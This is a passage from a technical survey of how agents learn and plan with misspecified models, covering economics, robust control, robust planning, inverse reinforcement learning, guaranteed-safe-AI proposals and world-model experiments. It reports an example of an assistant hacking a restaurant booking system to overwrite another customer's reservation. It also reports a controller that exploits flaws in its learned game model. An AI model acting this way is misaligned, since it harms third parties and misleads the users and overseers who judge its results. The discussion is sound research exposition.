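A worker who starts with low effort concludes from the tax bills that the rate is a quarter, calculates that high effort would be worth 1.1, and switches. The worker then infers a rate of a half from the new tax bills. At that rate, low effort would be worth 0.5, less than the 0.6 the worker gets from high effort, so the worker continues with high effort even though low effort is really worth 0.75.

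The worker expects 0.6 and gets 0.6 on average, so comparing the average result with the prediction would reveal no error. In Lanzani's version, the spread of the data could still reveal one, because the worker's model assumes that tax rates vary at random more than they do (a variance of 2 instead of 1). If the model also had the variance right, it would correctly predict everything a worker on high effort sees, and no test on data from high effort alone could expose the false premise. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the model correctly predicts whatever the agent's own actions let the agent observe but may be wrong about the rest. To discover the false premise, the worker would have to try low effort again or have kept the old tax bills.

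Some people seem to think about tax this way. Lanzani cites a 2020 study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40% of people had beliefs that fitted a simplified, linear tax schedule, although 20% fewer acted on them.

An agent's actions can also create false evidence about their own effects. Esponda and Pouzo analyse a story from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman about an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, each performance is pure chance and feedback has no effect. Students who did worse than average improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average the next time, and students who did better than average decline by the same amount. The instructor's model leaves out this regression to the mean, so the instructor concludes that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it, and starts to criticise moderately good performances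 too. In equilibrium, only the damage that unfair criticism does to the instructor's reputation limits the criticism, and if that damage shrinks towards zero, the instructor ends up criticising everyone.

### A monopolist whose price never settles

An agent that learns with a wrong model can also keep switching between actions without ever settling on one. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a monopolist who chooses between two prices and considers two models of demand, both wrong. The price never converges, according to the summary of this result in Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*.

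A numerical example shows why. Real demand at price p averages 42 − 4p, and actual sales vary around that average with a standard deviation of one. The monopolist considers an optimistic model, 40 − 3p, and a pessimistic one, 33 − 3p. The prices and the real demand come from Esponda and Pouzo's version of the problem, and the two models are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Price | Real demand | Real revenue | Optimistic model: demand | Optimistic model: revenue | Pessimistic model: demand | Pessimistic model: revenue |
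|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 68 | 34 | 68 | 27 | 54 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 3 | 30 |

A monopolist who believes the optimistic model charges 10 and expects to sell 10 units, but sells only about 2. That is much closer to the pessimistic model's forecast of 3, so the monopolist comes to believe that model and cuts the price to 2, the best price under it. Sales rise to about 34 units, the number the optimistic model predicts at that price, so the monopolist returns to the optimistic model and raises the price back to 10.

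If the monopolist always charges the price with the higher expected revenue, in the long run it charges 2 in nine periods out of sixteen and its revenue averages 47. A seller who considered only the price 2 would make 68.

The cycle depends on the direction of the error. Both models underestimate how strongly customers react to price, so demand looks weak when the price is high and strong when it is low. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a similar monopolist, who picks a model at random in each period, with probability proportional to the model's current weight. If that monopolist overestimates customers' sensitivity instead, this kind of cycle cannot arise. Either the data at each price favour the model that recommends that price, so the monopolist can get stuck at either one, or the data favour the same model at both prices.

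The share of time spent at each price may settle even when the price itself never does. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto show that, under fairly general conditions, if these shares settle, they form a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In Esponda and Pouzo's own version of the example, the monopolist considers every intercept from 33 to 40 and every slope from 3 to 3.5. These ranges still exclude the truth, but the extra flexibility removes most of the loss. In the only equilibrium, the price is 2 in 35 periods out of 36, and revenue averages almost 67.

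### False premises that do no harm

A wrong model can lead to the right decision if it gets the relevant quantity right. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a second kind of taxpayer, who believes that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. This is also false, because the real schedule is curved. But the taxpayer's income varies a little by chance from year to year, and from these variations the taxpayer can learn how much tax is due on an extra unit of income near the current level. If the variations follow a normal distribution, the taxpayer's estimate of this extra tax is right on average and leads to the best level of effort.

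Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, prove a similar result for a seller who assumes that demand is a straight line when it is really a curve. In each stage, the seller tries the price that currently looks best and a slightly different one, fits a new line to the sales, and calculates a new best price. Under fairly general conditions, the price converges to the true best price. Lost revenue grows about as slowly as it would if the seller had known the right kind of curve from the start.

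The method works because two nearby prices reveal the height and slope of the real demand curve at that point. Write demand as λ(p) and its slope as λ′(p). Revenue is p × λ(p), and at its peak

λ(p) + p λ′(p) = 0

This equation involves only the height and slope at p, and the fitted line gets both right. The line may be badly wrong at distant prices, but the seller keeps refitting it and uses it only near the current price.

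The seller needs both the price experiments and a model with enough adjustable parameters to match the height and slope of the demand curve. Besbes and Zeevi show that if the model has only one adjustable parameter, prices can settle at the wrong level or oscillate. They add that a seller whose price oscillates might wrongly conclude that a stable market keeps changing. The model alone can therefore cause what looks like degradation after a change in conditions.

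### How large the loss can be

The reasoning behind the simulation lemma's limit of 2B also limits how much worse a single choice can be than the best one:

loss ≤ (underestimate of the best action) + (overestimate of the chosen action)

For the worker who pays tax, the model undervalues low effort by 0.25 and values high effort correctly. The loss is therefore at most 0.25, and the actual loss is 0.15.

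A good fit limits only one of these two terms. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, if the model's predictions about an action have a KL divergence K from the truth, its error about the action's average payoff is at most

(highest payoff − lowest payoff) × √(K/2)

In the betting game, payoffs range from −1 to 1 and K is about 0.081, so the limit on the error is 0.403, and the actual error is 0.4. An agent whose model closely fits the results of its usual actions can't suffer a large shortfall on them. But that fit doesn't limit how much the agent undervalues an action it never takes, so it can keep missing a much better one. The simulation lemma's guarantee for longer plans has the same gap, because it also depends on the model's errors about actions the agent avoids.

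### Learning what a person wants

An agent that works for people has to learn what they want, usually from their behaviour or feedback. To do this, it needs a model of how people choose, and that model can also have false premises. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk by Dragan (2024), gives the example of an assistant told to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up. A learner that assumes the user knows how the assistant got the table will conclude that the user approves of the method.

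Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. The learner has a model f that turns any reward function into the policy a person with those preferences would follow. The person really chooses according to some other rule g. In the limit of unlimited data, the learner sees the person's policy g(R) exactly and looks for a reward function R′ that explains it:

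f(R′) = g(R)

If f is wrong, R′ may differ from the person's true reward function R, and more observations of the same behaviour will not help.

A common choice for f is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that worse mistakes are rarer. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value to the person and β measures how consistently the person chooses. Other learners assume that people always choose optimally.

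In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors in these models are harmless, and a wrong β is one of them. If coffee is worth 1 more than tea to someone with a β of 1, that person picks coffee 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 2 infers that coffee is worth only 0.5 more. It halves every other difference in value too, so the ranking of all policies stays the same.

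Boltzmann rationality tolerates much larger errors if the learner only needs to identify the best policy. The person only has to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. But if the learner needs the whole ranking, for instance because the best policy may not be available, a wrong β is the only error that is always harmless. The assumption that people choose optimally tolerates no errors, even for identifying the best policy.

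None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what the person's actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated. If there is any error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would produce a slightly wrong reward function, but had left the question open.

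The mechanism is easy to see with some invented numbers. A person can take a direct route worth 1 or a two-step detour worth 0, and discounts the future by 0.90 per step. The learner assumes 0.91. It looks for rewards that make the direct route better by 1, and the simplest solution is that both steps of the detour pay nothing. But the behaviour fits equally well if the first step pays 910 and the second costs 1,000, because

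910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0

With the person's real discount factor, that detour would be worth 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10, ten times as much as the direct route. A learner that picked this solution would explain every choice the person made but infer the opposite of their real preference. Larger numbers can make the distortion arbitrarily large.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Someone who barely cares about a choice acts almost at random, whichever option they prefer, so opposite goals can produce nearly identical behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if the learner considers only reward functions of a fixed overall size.

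These are worst-case results. A learner that prefers simple explanations would choose the one in which the detour gives no reward over the one in which it gives a reward of 910 and then a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that such a preference, or outside knowledge about the person's goals, can rule out the damaging solutions, as long as it does not also rule out the person's true goals. Learning the model of choice from the same data does not solve the problem in general. As they note, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a single set of behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to recover both a person's goals and how the person chooses.

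### Would a rich enough prior solve the problem?

An obvious reply is that all these agents considered too few possibilities. If the betting agent had also given some weight to 0.6, it would have found the truth and bet on heads. This reply assumes that the agent's model gives the truth some weight from the start, which is called realisability or correct specification.

Realisability is a powerful assumption. Suppose the true process starts with weight w. The agent's overall prediction is a weighted average over all its possibilities, so it gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the truth gives it. If one adds up the expected KL divergence of the agent's predictions from the truth over every future observation, it follows that

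total divergence ≤ log(1/w)

For a weight of one in a million, the total is at most 13.8, even over an infinite future. Once the betting agent has settled on 0.4, each flip adds 0.081 to its total, which passes 13.8 after 171 flips and never stops growing.

Adding possibilities without including the truth has no such guarantee. The monopolist gained from considering a wider range of models, but a bettor who considers only a probability of 0.9 makes money, then loses money after adding 0.4, even though 0.4 is closer to the truth.

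Even with realisability, an agent can stay wrong about actions it never tries, and a far-sighted agent may still not experiment enough to find out. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a decision maker who takes the value of information into account and whose prior includes the truth. It proves that, for every discount factor below one, a wrong Berk-Nash equilibrium of the kind it studies can persist. If the decision maker's initial beliefs are concentrated closely enough around that equilibrium, the probability of staying there is as close to one as desired.

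It is also doubtful that an agent smaller than its world can satisfy realisability. The world contains the agent and other things, so it can be in more states than the agent can, and the agent cannot hold a complete picture of it. The agent might still consider the right laws, as realisability requires, because a world with a vast number of states may follow short laws. But the agent also has to calculate what those laws predict. If the calculation is too large, the agent must act on an approximation, which is a different model and usually a false one.

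A stronger argument uses the limit on total divergence. Suppose the world contains a machine with a red light and a green one. In each round, the machine repeats the agent's calculation of each light's probability and switches on the less probable light. The agent therefore never gives the light that comes on a probability above one half, so its divergence from the truth grows by at least log 2, or 0.69, every round. If the agent had given this world a weight of one in a million, the limit would be 13.8, and the total would pass it by round 20, which is impossible. Any other positive weight leads to the same contradiction, so the agent must have given the true world zero weight.

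This works against any agent, however many possibilities it considers, if some part of the world can reproduce its calculations. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a prior that gives weight to every process a computer could generate. This prior avoids the contradiction only because no computer can calculate its predictions exactly.

The machine is contrived, but a trader faces a similar problem when competitors work out its forecasts and bet against them. The argument also allows an agent with a narrower task to model some things exactly. A chess program, for example, can contain the exact rules, but it still has to guess how its opponent will play.

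## Proofs about cautious choice: acting well without knowing which premise is false

An agent that cannot list every possible world may still be able to choose actions that work tolerably well if its model is wrong. Control engineers found in the 1970s that controllers that were optimal for their models could be dangerously fragile. They responded by looking for the best guaranteed result across many models instead of the best result in one. Operations researchers, economists and AI researchers have since developed the same idea in different ways.

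### Optimal controllers with no margin for error

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands, like an autopilot that reads a compass and moves a rudder. The standard optimal design of the 1970s was called LQG, after its assumptions of linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. If a controller of this family can measure the whole state of the system, the system stays stable even if commands have little more than half the effect the model predicts, or many times the predicted effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no such guarantee when the controller has to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements.

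The proof is a counterexample with two quantities, x₁ and x₂, that both grow if left alone. The controller sees only x₁, with some noise, and its command u acts on x₂:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m·u + w

Here w is a random disturbance and m is the strength of the actuator, the part that carries out commands. The model takes it for granted that m = 1. The optimal controller depends on two numbers, f and d. The first rises with the importance the designer gives to keeping the system near zero, and the other with the size of the disturbances the designer expects. Both are always above 4, and the system can be stable only if

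1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

As f and d approach 4, this range widens to between 0.875 and 1.0625, which is still narrow for real machinery. Larger values shrink the range towards nothing. If both are 100, it runs from 0.9902 to 1.0001, so an actuator 0.02% stronger than the model assumes makes the errors grow without limit. Designers of the time often raised these settings because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to errors. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of the example with a similar range, from 0.9802 to 1.0007.

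A less fragile controller exists for the same system. A standard PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its running total and its rate of change, can keep the system stable at any actuator strength above about a third of the expected one. If the actuator is slightly stronger than expected, the optimal controller therefore does far worse than this cruder one, so an arbitrarily small model error can reverse which controller is better. The simulation lemma doesn't rule this out, because it assumes bounded rewards and a discount factor, whereas in Doyle's example the cost has no upper limit and the future counts as much as the present.

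LQG minimises the average effect of random noise. *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) describes how engineers in the 1980s developed H-infinity control, which instead limits the largest factor by which a system can amplify any disturbance. That limit also guarantees stability for every system within a certain distance of the model. Doyle calls H-infinity control a compromise on performance, made to have one measure for both noise and model error. By then he also thought the whole notion of guaranteed margins was "a bit silly". The practical advice in the 1978 paper was only that designers should test the margins of each controller they build.

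*Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) designs controllers for LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. Every pure LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had poor stability margins, whereas the hand-tuned one was stable enough to use. Adding an H-infinity limit to the LQG problem remedied this.

Robust design can't help every system, because some are fragile under any controller, as Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*. They also prove a lower bound on the extra cost of a controller learned from a given amount of data, whatever the learning method. Some fragile systems, including a variant of Doyle's, require a very large amount of data. The bound concerns estimation error and implies that experiments should concentrate on the parameters that matter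 most for control.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

Robust planning extends this approach to tasks with separate situations and choices. The planner starts with an uncertainty set U, which contains every set of transition probabilities P that it considers plausible, and gives each policy its worst-case value:

V_robust(π) = the lowest V_P(π) for any P in U

It then picks the policy for which this value is highest. Suppose the delivery company has no traffic report but now knows that the bridge is sometimes shut. If the chance of closure is p, the bridge takes 5 + 50p minutes on average and the ring road takes 12. If the company thinks p is at most 20%, the bridge's worst-case average is 15 minutes, so the cautious choice is the ring road. If it thinks p is at most 10%, the worst-case average is 10 minutes, so the van takes the bridge.

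With many steps, the planner can't check every policy against every model. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently worked out a faster way. The planner works backwards from the end of the task, as ordinary planners do, but at each step it assumes the worst distribution for the next situation s′:

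V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of E_p( r + γV(s′) ) ]

Here U(s, a) is the set of plausible distributions after action a in situation s. For suitable sets, the inner minimum is quick to compute, and Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost".

The shortcut depends on an independence assumption called rectangularity. If an imaginary opponent chooses the worst case, rectangularity means that its choice for one situation and action does not restrict its choices elsewhere or later. Iyengar warns that the assumption is not always appropriate.

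*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of how much an agent can lose by ignoring its own experience. The example can be pictured as two doors, one of which always leads to a prize of 1 and the other always to an empty room. The agent doesn't know which door is which, and after each visit it returns to the start and chooses again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best guarantee for an agent that ignores its experience is 2.37, which it gets by choosing at random every time. An agent that chooses at random once and then uses what it saw is guaranteed 4.29 on average, out of a possible 4.74.

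If the sets are independent instead, the opponent can choose where each door leads without regard to the other. In the worst case both doors lead to the empty room, and every policy is worth zero. The planner can no longer assume that one door is good, so it has no reason to learn which. Its guarantee is true but useless for choosing a policy, because it is zero for all of them.

Keeping the connection between the doors is harder. The best policy may have to depend on what has already happened, and working out the worst case for even one policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that this hardness result does not apply to one useful class of sets, so planners may sometimes be able to use a realistic set and still calculate quickly.

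### Where the uncertainty set comes from

Iyengar builds his sets from data, as do Nilim and El Ghaoui. Each set includes every distribution whose KL divergence from the recorded frequencies is below a limit, chosen so that the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. For an event with two possible outcomes and n observations, the usual limit at that level is about 1.92/n, so the set shrinks as records accumulate.

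This handles estimation error sensibly, but it can leave a false premise in place. Suppose the company has records from 100 summer days, and the bridge was open on all of them. One of Nilim and El Ghaoui's sets contains only the distributions that predict the records well enough. Here it allows any chance of closure up to about 1.9%, so the worst-case average for the bridge is just under 6 minutes. The van therefore takes the bridge, but in a winter when the bridge is shut one day in five, the trip averages 15 minutes.

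Iyengar's main set uses the divergence in the other direction, which measures how badly the recorded frequencies would predict data from each candidate. Those frequencies give closures a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite for any candidate that allows a closure, and the set excludes that candidate. A planner could use this set at 99.9% confidence and still be certain that the bridge will be open.

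### The Hansen–Sargent criterion

Economists borrowed optimal control theory in the 1970s, just as control engineers were discovering that policies designed for a correct model could perform badly. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, brought the remedy over too. Instead of drawing a sharp boundary around the plausible models, they let the imaginary opponent choose any distribution p but charge it for moving away from the agent's model q. In Lanzani's notation, the value of an action a is

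value of a = min over p of [ E_p(u) + (1/λ) KL(p ‖ q) ]

where u is the payoff from the action. The number λ measures caution. If it is close to zero, distortions are so expensive that the agent simply trusts its model. If it is very large, they are nearly free, and the agent judges each action by the worst outcome that its model considers possible.

The minimum has a simple solution. The opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(−λu), which makes bad outcomes more likely, and rescales. Putting this back into the formula gives

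value of a = −(1/λ) ln E_q( e^(−λu) )

The agent from the betting game, which had settled on a 0.4 chance of heads when the truth was 0.6, shows how this works. According to its model, a bet on tails wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4. The cautious value of that bet is

−(1/λ) ln( 0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4e^λ )

Staying out is worth zero, so the agent declines the bet if the expression inside the logarithm is greater than 1. Writing z for e^λ and multiplying through by z, this condition becomes

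0.4z² − z + 0.6 > 0, or (z − 1)(0.4z − 0.6) > 0

Since λ is positive, z is greater than 1, and the condition holds when z > 1.5. The agent therefore declines once λ exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Caution ends its losses, but the agent still doesn't make the profitable bet on heads.

The criterion also comes with a guarantee. For any distribution p,

E_p(u) ≥ (cautious value of the action) − (1/λ) KL(p ‖ q)

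This follows from the definition of the minimum, and it holds whether or not anyone thought of p beforehand. At λ = ln 1.5, the bet on tails has a cautious value of zero. The real coin's divergence from the model is 0.081, so the agent can lose at most 0.081/0.405 = 0.2 a round, and it loses exactly that much.

Like Iyengar's set, the guarantee offers no protection when the model gives a possible outcome a probability of zero, because the divergence is then infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound. The warehouse software treats a six-day delivery as impossible, so no value of λ would make it hold more stock. Hansen and Sargent instead consider errors that are hard to detect in a sample of ordinary size, such as a slightly wrong account of how inflation responds to interest rates.

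A suitable value of λ also depends on the stakes. If each bet were for 100 instead of 1, the agent would decline once λ exceeded 0.0041. Hansen and Sargent suggest using the data to choose λ, so that the agent guards against models it could not easily distinguish from its own with the records it has.

### Guarantees from incomplete hypotheses

These methods all start from one central model. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced a more ambitious approach called infra-Bayesianism. It keeps the Bayesian idea of learning which of many hypotheses is right, but each hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

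In the betting game, an ordinary Bayesian agent has a true hypothesis about the coin only if its list includes a 0.6 chance of heads. An infra-Bayesian agent could instead have the hypothesis "each flip lands heads with a chance of at least 55%", which is also true of this coin. This hypothesis allows the chance to vary in any way from flip to flip, as long as it never falls below 55%. An agent that knew the hypothesis was true could bet on heads and be sure of averaging at least 0.1 a round.

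This also avoids the problem posed by the machine with the two lights, which no Bayesian agent could include among its possibilities. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave open which light comes on and still make firm predictions about everything else in the room.

The aim is to prove an upper bound on regret, which is the difference between the result an agent could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start and the result it gets. If regret after T rounds is at most 10√T, for example, the average regret per round is at most 1 after 100 rounds and at most 0.1 after 10,000.

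*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves bounds of this kind for agents whose hypotheses are sets, against an opponent that can react to everything the agent has done. One type of hypothesis recommends a single action in each situation and states only that, after this action, the reward plus a score for the next situation will average at least a certain amount. It makes no prediction about other actions. Finding fast algorithms is outside the paper's scope, so its bounds show what an agent could learn in principle. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), agents whose hypotheses are sets, called infra-Bayesian agents, do better than classical ones in the worst case.

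Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realisability assumption but doesn't remove it, since at least one hypothesis on the list still has to be true. Adding "anything can happen" to the list ensures this, but an agent that relies on that hypothesis is guaranteed nothing beyond what its safest action provides. Narrower hypotheses give stronger guarantees but are more likely to be false. If every hypothesis about a coin gives one side at least a 65% chance, and the real coin is closer to fair than that, then none of them is true and the agent has no guarantee of winning anything.

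Regret bounds also treat mistakes made while learning as losses that average out. This is reasonable for a bettor with plenty of money, but not when a single mistake can end the task.

### Safety proofs relative to a world model

For systems where one mistake could be disastrous, some researchers want a proof of safety before the system acts. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a general framework in 2024, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

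- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a quantitative bound on the risk, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

This approach is attractive partly because nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside. A very capable system can search for a plan by any method, as long as the plan comes with a proof that a simpler program can check.

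The obvious objection is that a proof guarantees its conclusion only if the model is right. If the model assumes that the bridge is always open, we can easily prove that a van arrives within five minutes. The proof is valid, but the van will still be late when the bridge is closed. A powerful optimiser makes the problem worse, since its search may find a plan that passes only because the model leaves something out.

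Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is conservative. If the model allows for the bridge being shut at any time, it can support a proof of arrival only within 55 minutes rather than five, but that proof holds in both summer and winter. They also argue that people can inspect and test a model written out explicitly, which they can't easily do with one hidden in a neural network.

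The reply is sound when the range of possible behaviour is known, as it often is for engineered machines. But a conservative model protects only against the deviations it includes, so the 55-minute proof does not help if the bridge collapses under a van. If the model includes every danger, there may be no plan that anyone can prove safe.

Much of the mathematics for conservative models is still at an early stage. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple set up a programme to develop the framework, also helped fund the 2025 work on regret bounds. The infra-Bayesian comparison of 2026 cites new work from the same year on the foundations of sets of probabilities. The robust-planning methods described here apply to finite tables of situations, and LQG theory applies to linear systems. A proof about how an AI system's actions would affect a hospital or a financial market would need a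 trustworthy model of a far less regular system.

### What caution costs when the model is right

A cautious agent does worse than it could have whenever its model is correct. If the bridge is never shut, the van that takes the ring road wastes seven minutes on every trip. If the chance of heads really is 0.4, the cautious bettor gives up 0.2 a round.

Iyengar measured this loss on randomly generated problems in which an agent must decide when to stop a changing process. With an uncertainty set at the 95% level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimated model was exactly right, but its worst case was more than two and a half times as good. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical situations, and calls the experiments preliminary. The worst-case comparison also favours the robust policy by design, because that policy maximises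 the worst case over the same set that Iyengar used for the test.

Hansen and Sargent found the same trade-off in a small model of monetary policy, in which a central bank sets interest rates to keep inflation and output steady. They compared an ordinary optimal rule with two that were more cautious. The cautious rules did worse when the model was right and better when it was distorted enough. Here too, the distortions were the kind the cautious rules were designed to withstand.

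How much an agent loses by being cautious depends on which actions are available. If the van driver again has the traffic report, and the model includes closures, a driver who checks the report averages 6.4 minutes when the bridge is shut one day in five and 5 minutes when it is never shut. A planner that prepares for the worst case would choose this policy and would lose nothing if the bridge were always open. In the earlier case, caution added travel time because the only way to be safe was to avoid the bridge altogether.

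No fixed level of caution is right in every case. Lanzani asks for two modest properties: an agent should never do much worse in the long run than its safest action guarantees, and it should do nearly as well as possible if its model is right. Ordinary maximisers of expected payoff lack the first property, and Lanzani notes that an agent using the Hansen–Sargent criterion with a constant λ cannot have both. For example, the betting agent, which believes the chance of heads is 0.4, makes the same choice whether the real chance is 0.4 or 0.6. If λ is below 0.41, it loses money when the chance is 0.6, and if λ is above 0.41, it misses a good bet when the chance is 0.4. To do well in both cases, it would have to adjust its caution to how well its model fits the data.

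### Caution about the wrong thing

Choosing an uncertainty set requires deciding what might be wrong, and that decision is a further premise. How the imaginary opponent is penalised for distortions also matters. Fudenberg and Mudekereza's *Complexity and Misspecification* (2026) considers a risky action that yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with a 0.7 probability of success according to the agent's model. Under the Hansen–Sargent criterion with λ = 1, the worst-case probability of success is 0.46. Adding a penalty for complicated distortions lowers it to 0.44, even though the action and the data are the same.

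A poor choice of set can make a cautious planner do worse than an ordinary one. Suppose the ring road takes four minutes on average at night, but the company has few records of it and thinks the true average could be as high as six. In the model, the bridge still takes five minutes every time. An ordinary planner takes the ring road. A planner that prepares for the worst case takes the bridge, because five minutes is better than six. If the bridge is actually shut one night in ten, the cautious planner averages ten minutes, while the ordinary one averages six at most.

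Caution caused the harm here, because it makes an agent prefer options whose outcomes are less uncertain under its model. A model assigns the least uncertainty to its premises, so caution favours options that rely on them. The ring road looked risky only because the company had admitted that it didn't know the travel time.

The warehouse's managers could make a milder version of this mistake. They might guard against a surge in demand, from 10 units a day to 12, by raising the stock from 20 units to 24. The extra stock costs 1,460 a year. When a delivery takes six days, the warehouse runs 36 units short instead of 40, which saves 800. In a year with one such delivery and no surge in demand, the managers end up 660 worse off than if they had trusted the model completely.

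## Experiments in games and simulated tasks

Proofs show how a wrong model can affect a planner, but researchers need experiments to measure how often these effects occur and how much they lower the planner's score. Games and simulators suit this because researchers can run the same policy in the agent's model and in the real task, then compare the two scores. The rules also stay the same unless the researchers change them.

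### A learned copy of a shooting game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. In the real game, based on Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

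The training had four steps:

1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded what it saw and did.
2. One neural network learned to compress each picture into a short list of numbers.
3. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next compressed picture and whether the agent would die.
4. A small controller learned to play inside this model. An evolutionary search tried many versions of it and kept the ones that survived longest.

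In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting in some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller could put it out by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could read the model's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

The remedy was to make the copy more random. The model predicts several possible next pictures with different probabilities, for example one in which a monster fires and one in which it waits. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling. If the model gives a fireball a 10% chance, a temperature of 1 leaves that unchanged, 1.15 raises it to about 13%, 0.5 lowers it to about 1%, and 0.1 lowers it to less than one in three billion.

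Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied between attempts.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
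| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller's score was nearly perfect in the model and about the same as random play in the real game. The monsters in that version of the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so it could not learn to dodge. The network had learned that monsters shoot, but the low temperature setting gave the model the false premise that they don't.

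The gap closed as the temperature rose, and at 1.15 the agent did better in the real game than in the model. Above that, the model became too hard for the agent to learn much from. Scores in the model were highest at 0.10, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing the controllers in the real game.

Arumugam and colleagues found a similar pattern in their small random worlds when agents planned as if some of their own moves would be random. A moderate amount of randomness gave the best real results, and the best amount shrank as the agents' models improved with more data.

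### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Adding randomness blurs the accurate parts of a model along with the inaccurate ones. Later methods tried to locate the inaccurate parts. In 2018, Chua and colleagues planned with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task with much the same data. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little. A plan that scores well on average across the ensemble can't rely on one network's mistake.

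An agent that keeps practising in the real task has another protection. If its model overrates some action, the agent tries it, gets a poor result and adds that result to its data. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records can't do this. In 2020, two groups working on this problem, Yu and colleagues and Kidambi and colleagues, made planners pay for uncertainty. Yu and colleagues replaced the predicted reward r with

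r − λu

where u measures how uncertain the ensemble is about the result of an action and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five networks predict that a shortcut will earn 3, 9, 4, 10 and 4, and all five predict 5 for the familiar route. The shortcut has the higher average, 6. If u is the standard deviation of the predictions, about 2.9, and λ is 1, the shortcut's score drops to 3.1 and the planner takes the familiar route. Kidambi and colleagues used a cut-off instead. If the networks disagreed too much about an action, the model treated that action as ending the task with a low reward.

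Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalised value in the model is no higher than its real value if the penalty is at least as large as the harm the model's errors can do. Using disagreement between networks as the penalty doesn't guarantee that it is large enough. Five networks that learned from the delivery company's summer records would all predict an open bridge, so u would be close to zero even if the bridge were closed. An ensemble is good at revealing estimation error, but it can't reveal a false premise that all its members share.

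### Which prediction errors matter to a planner

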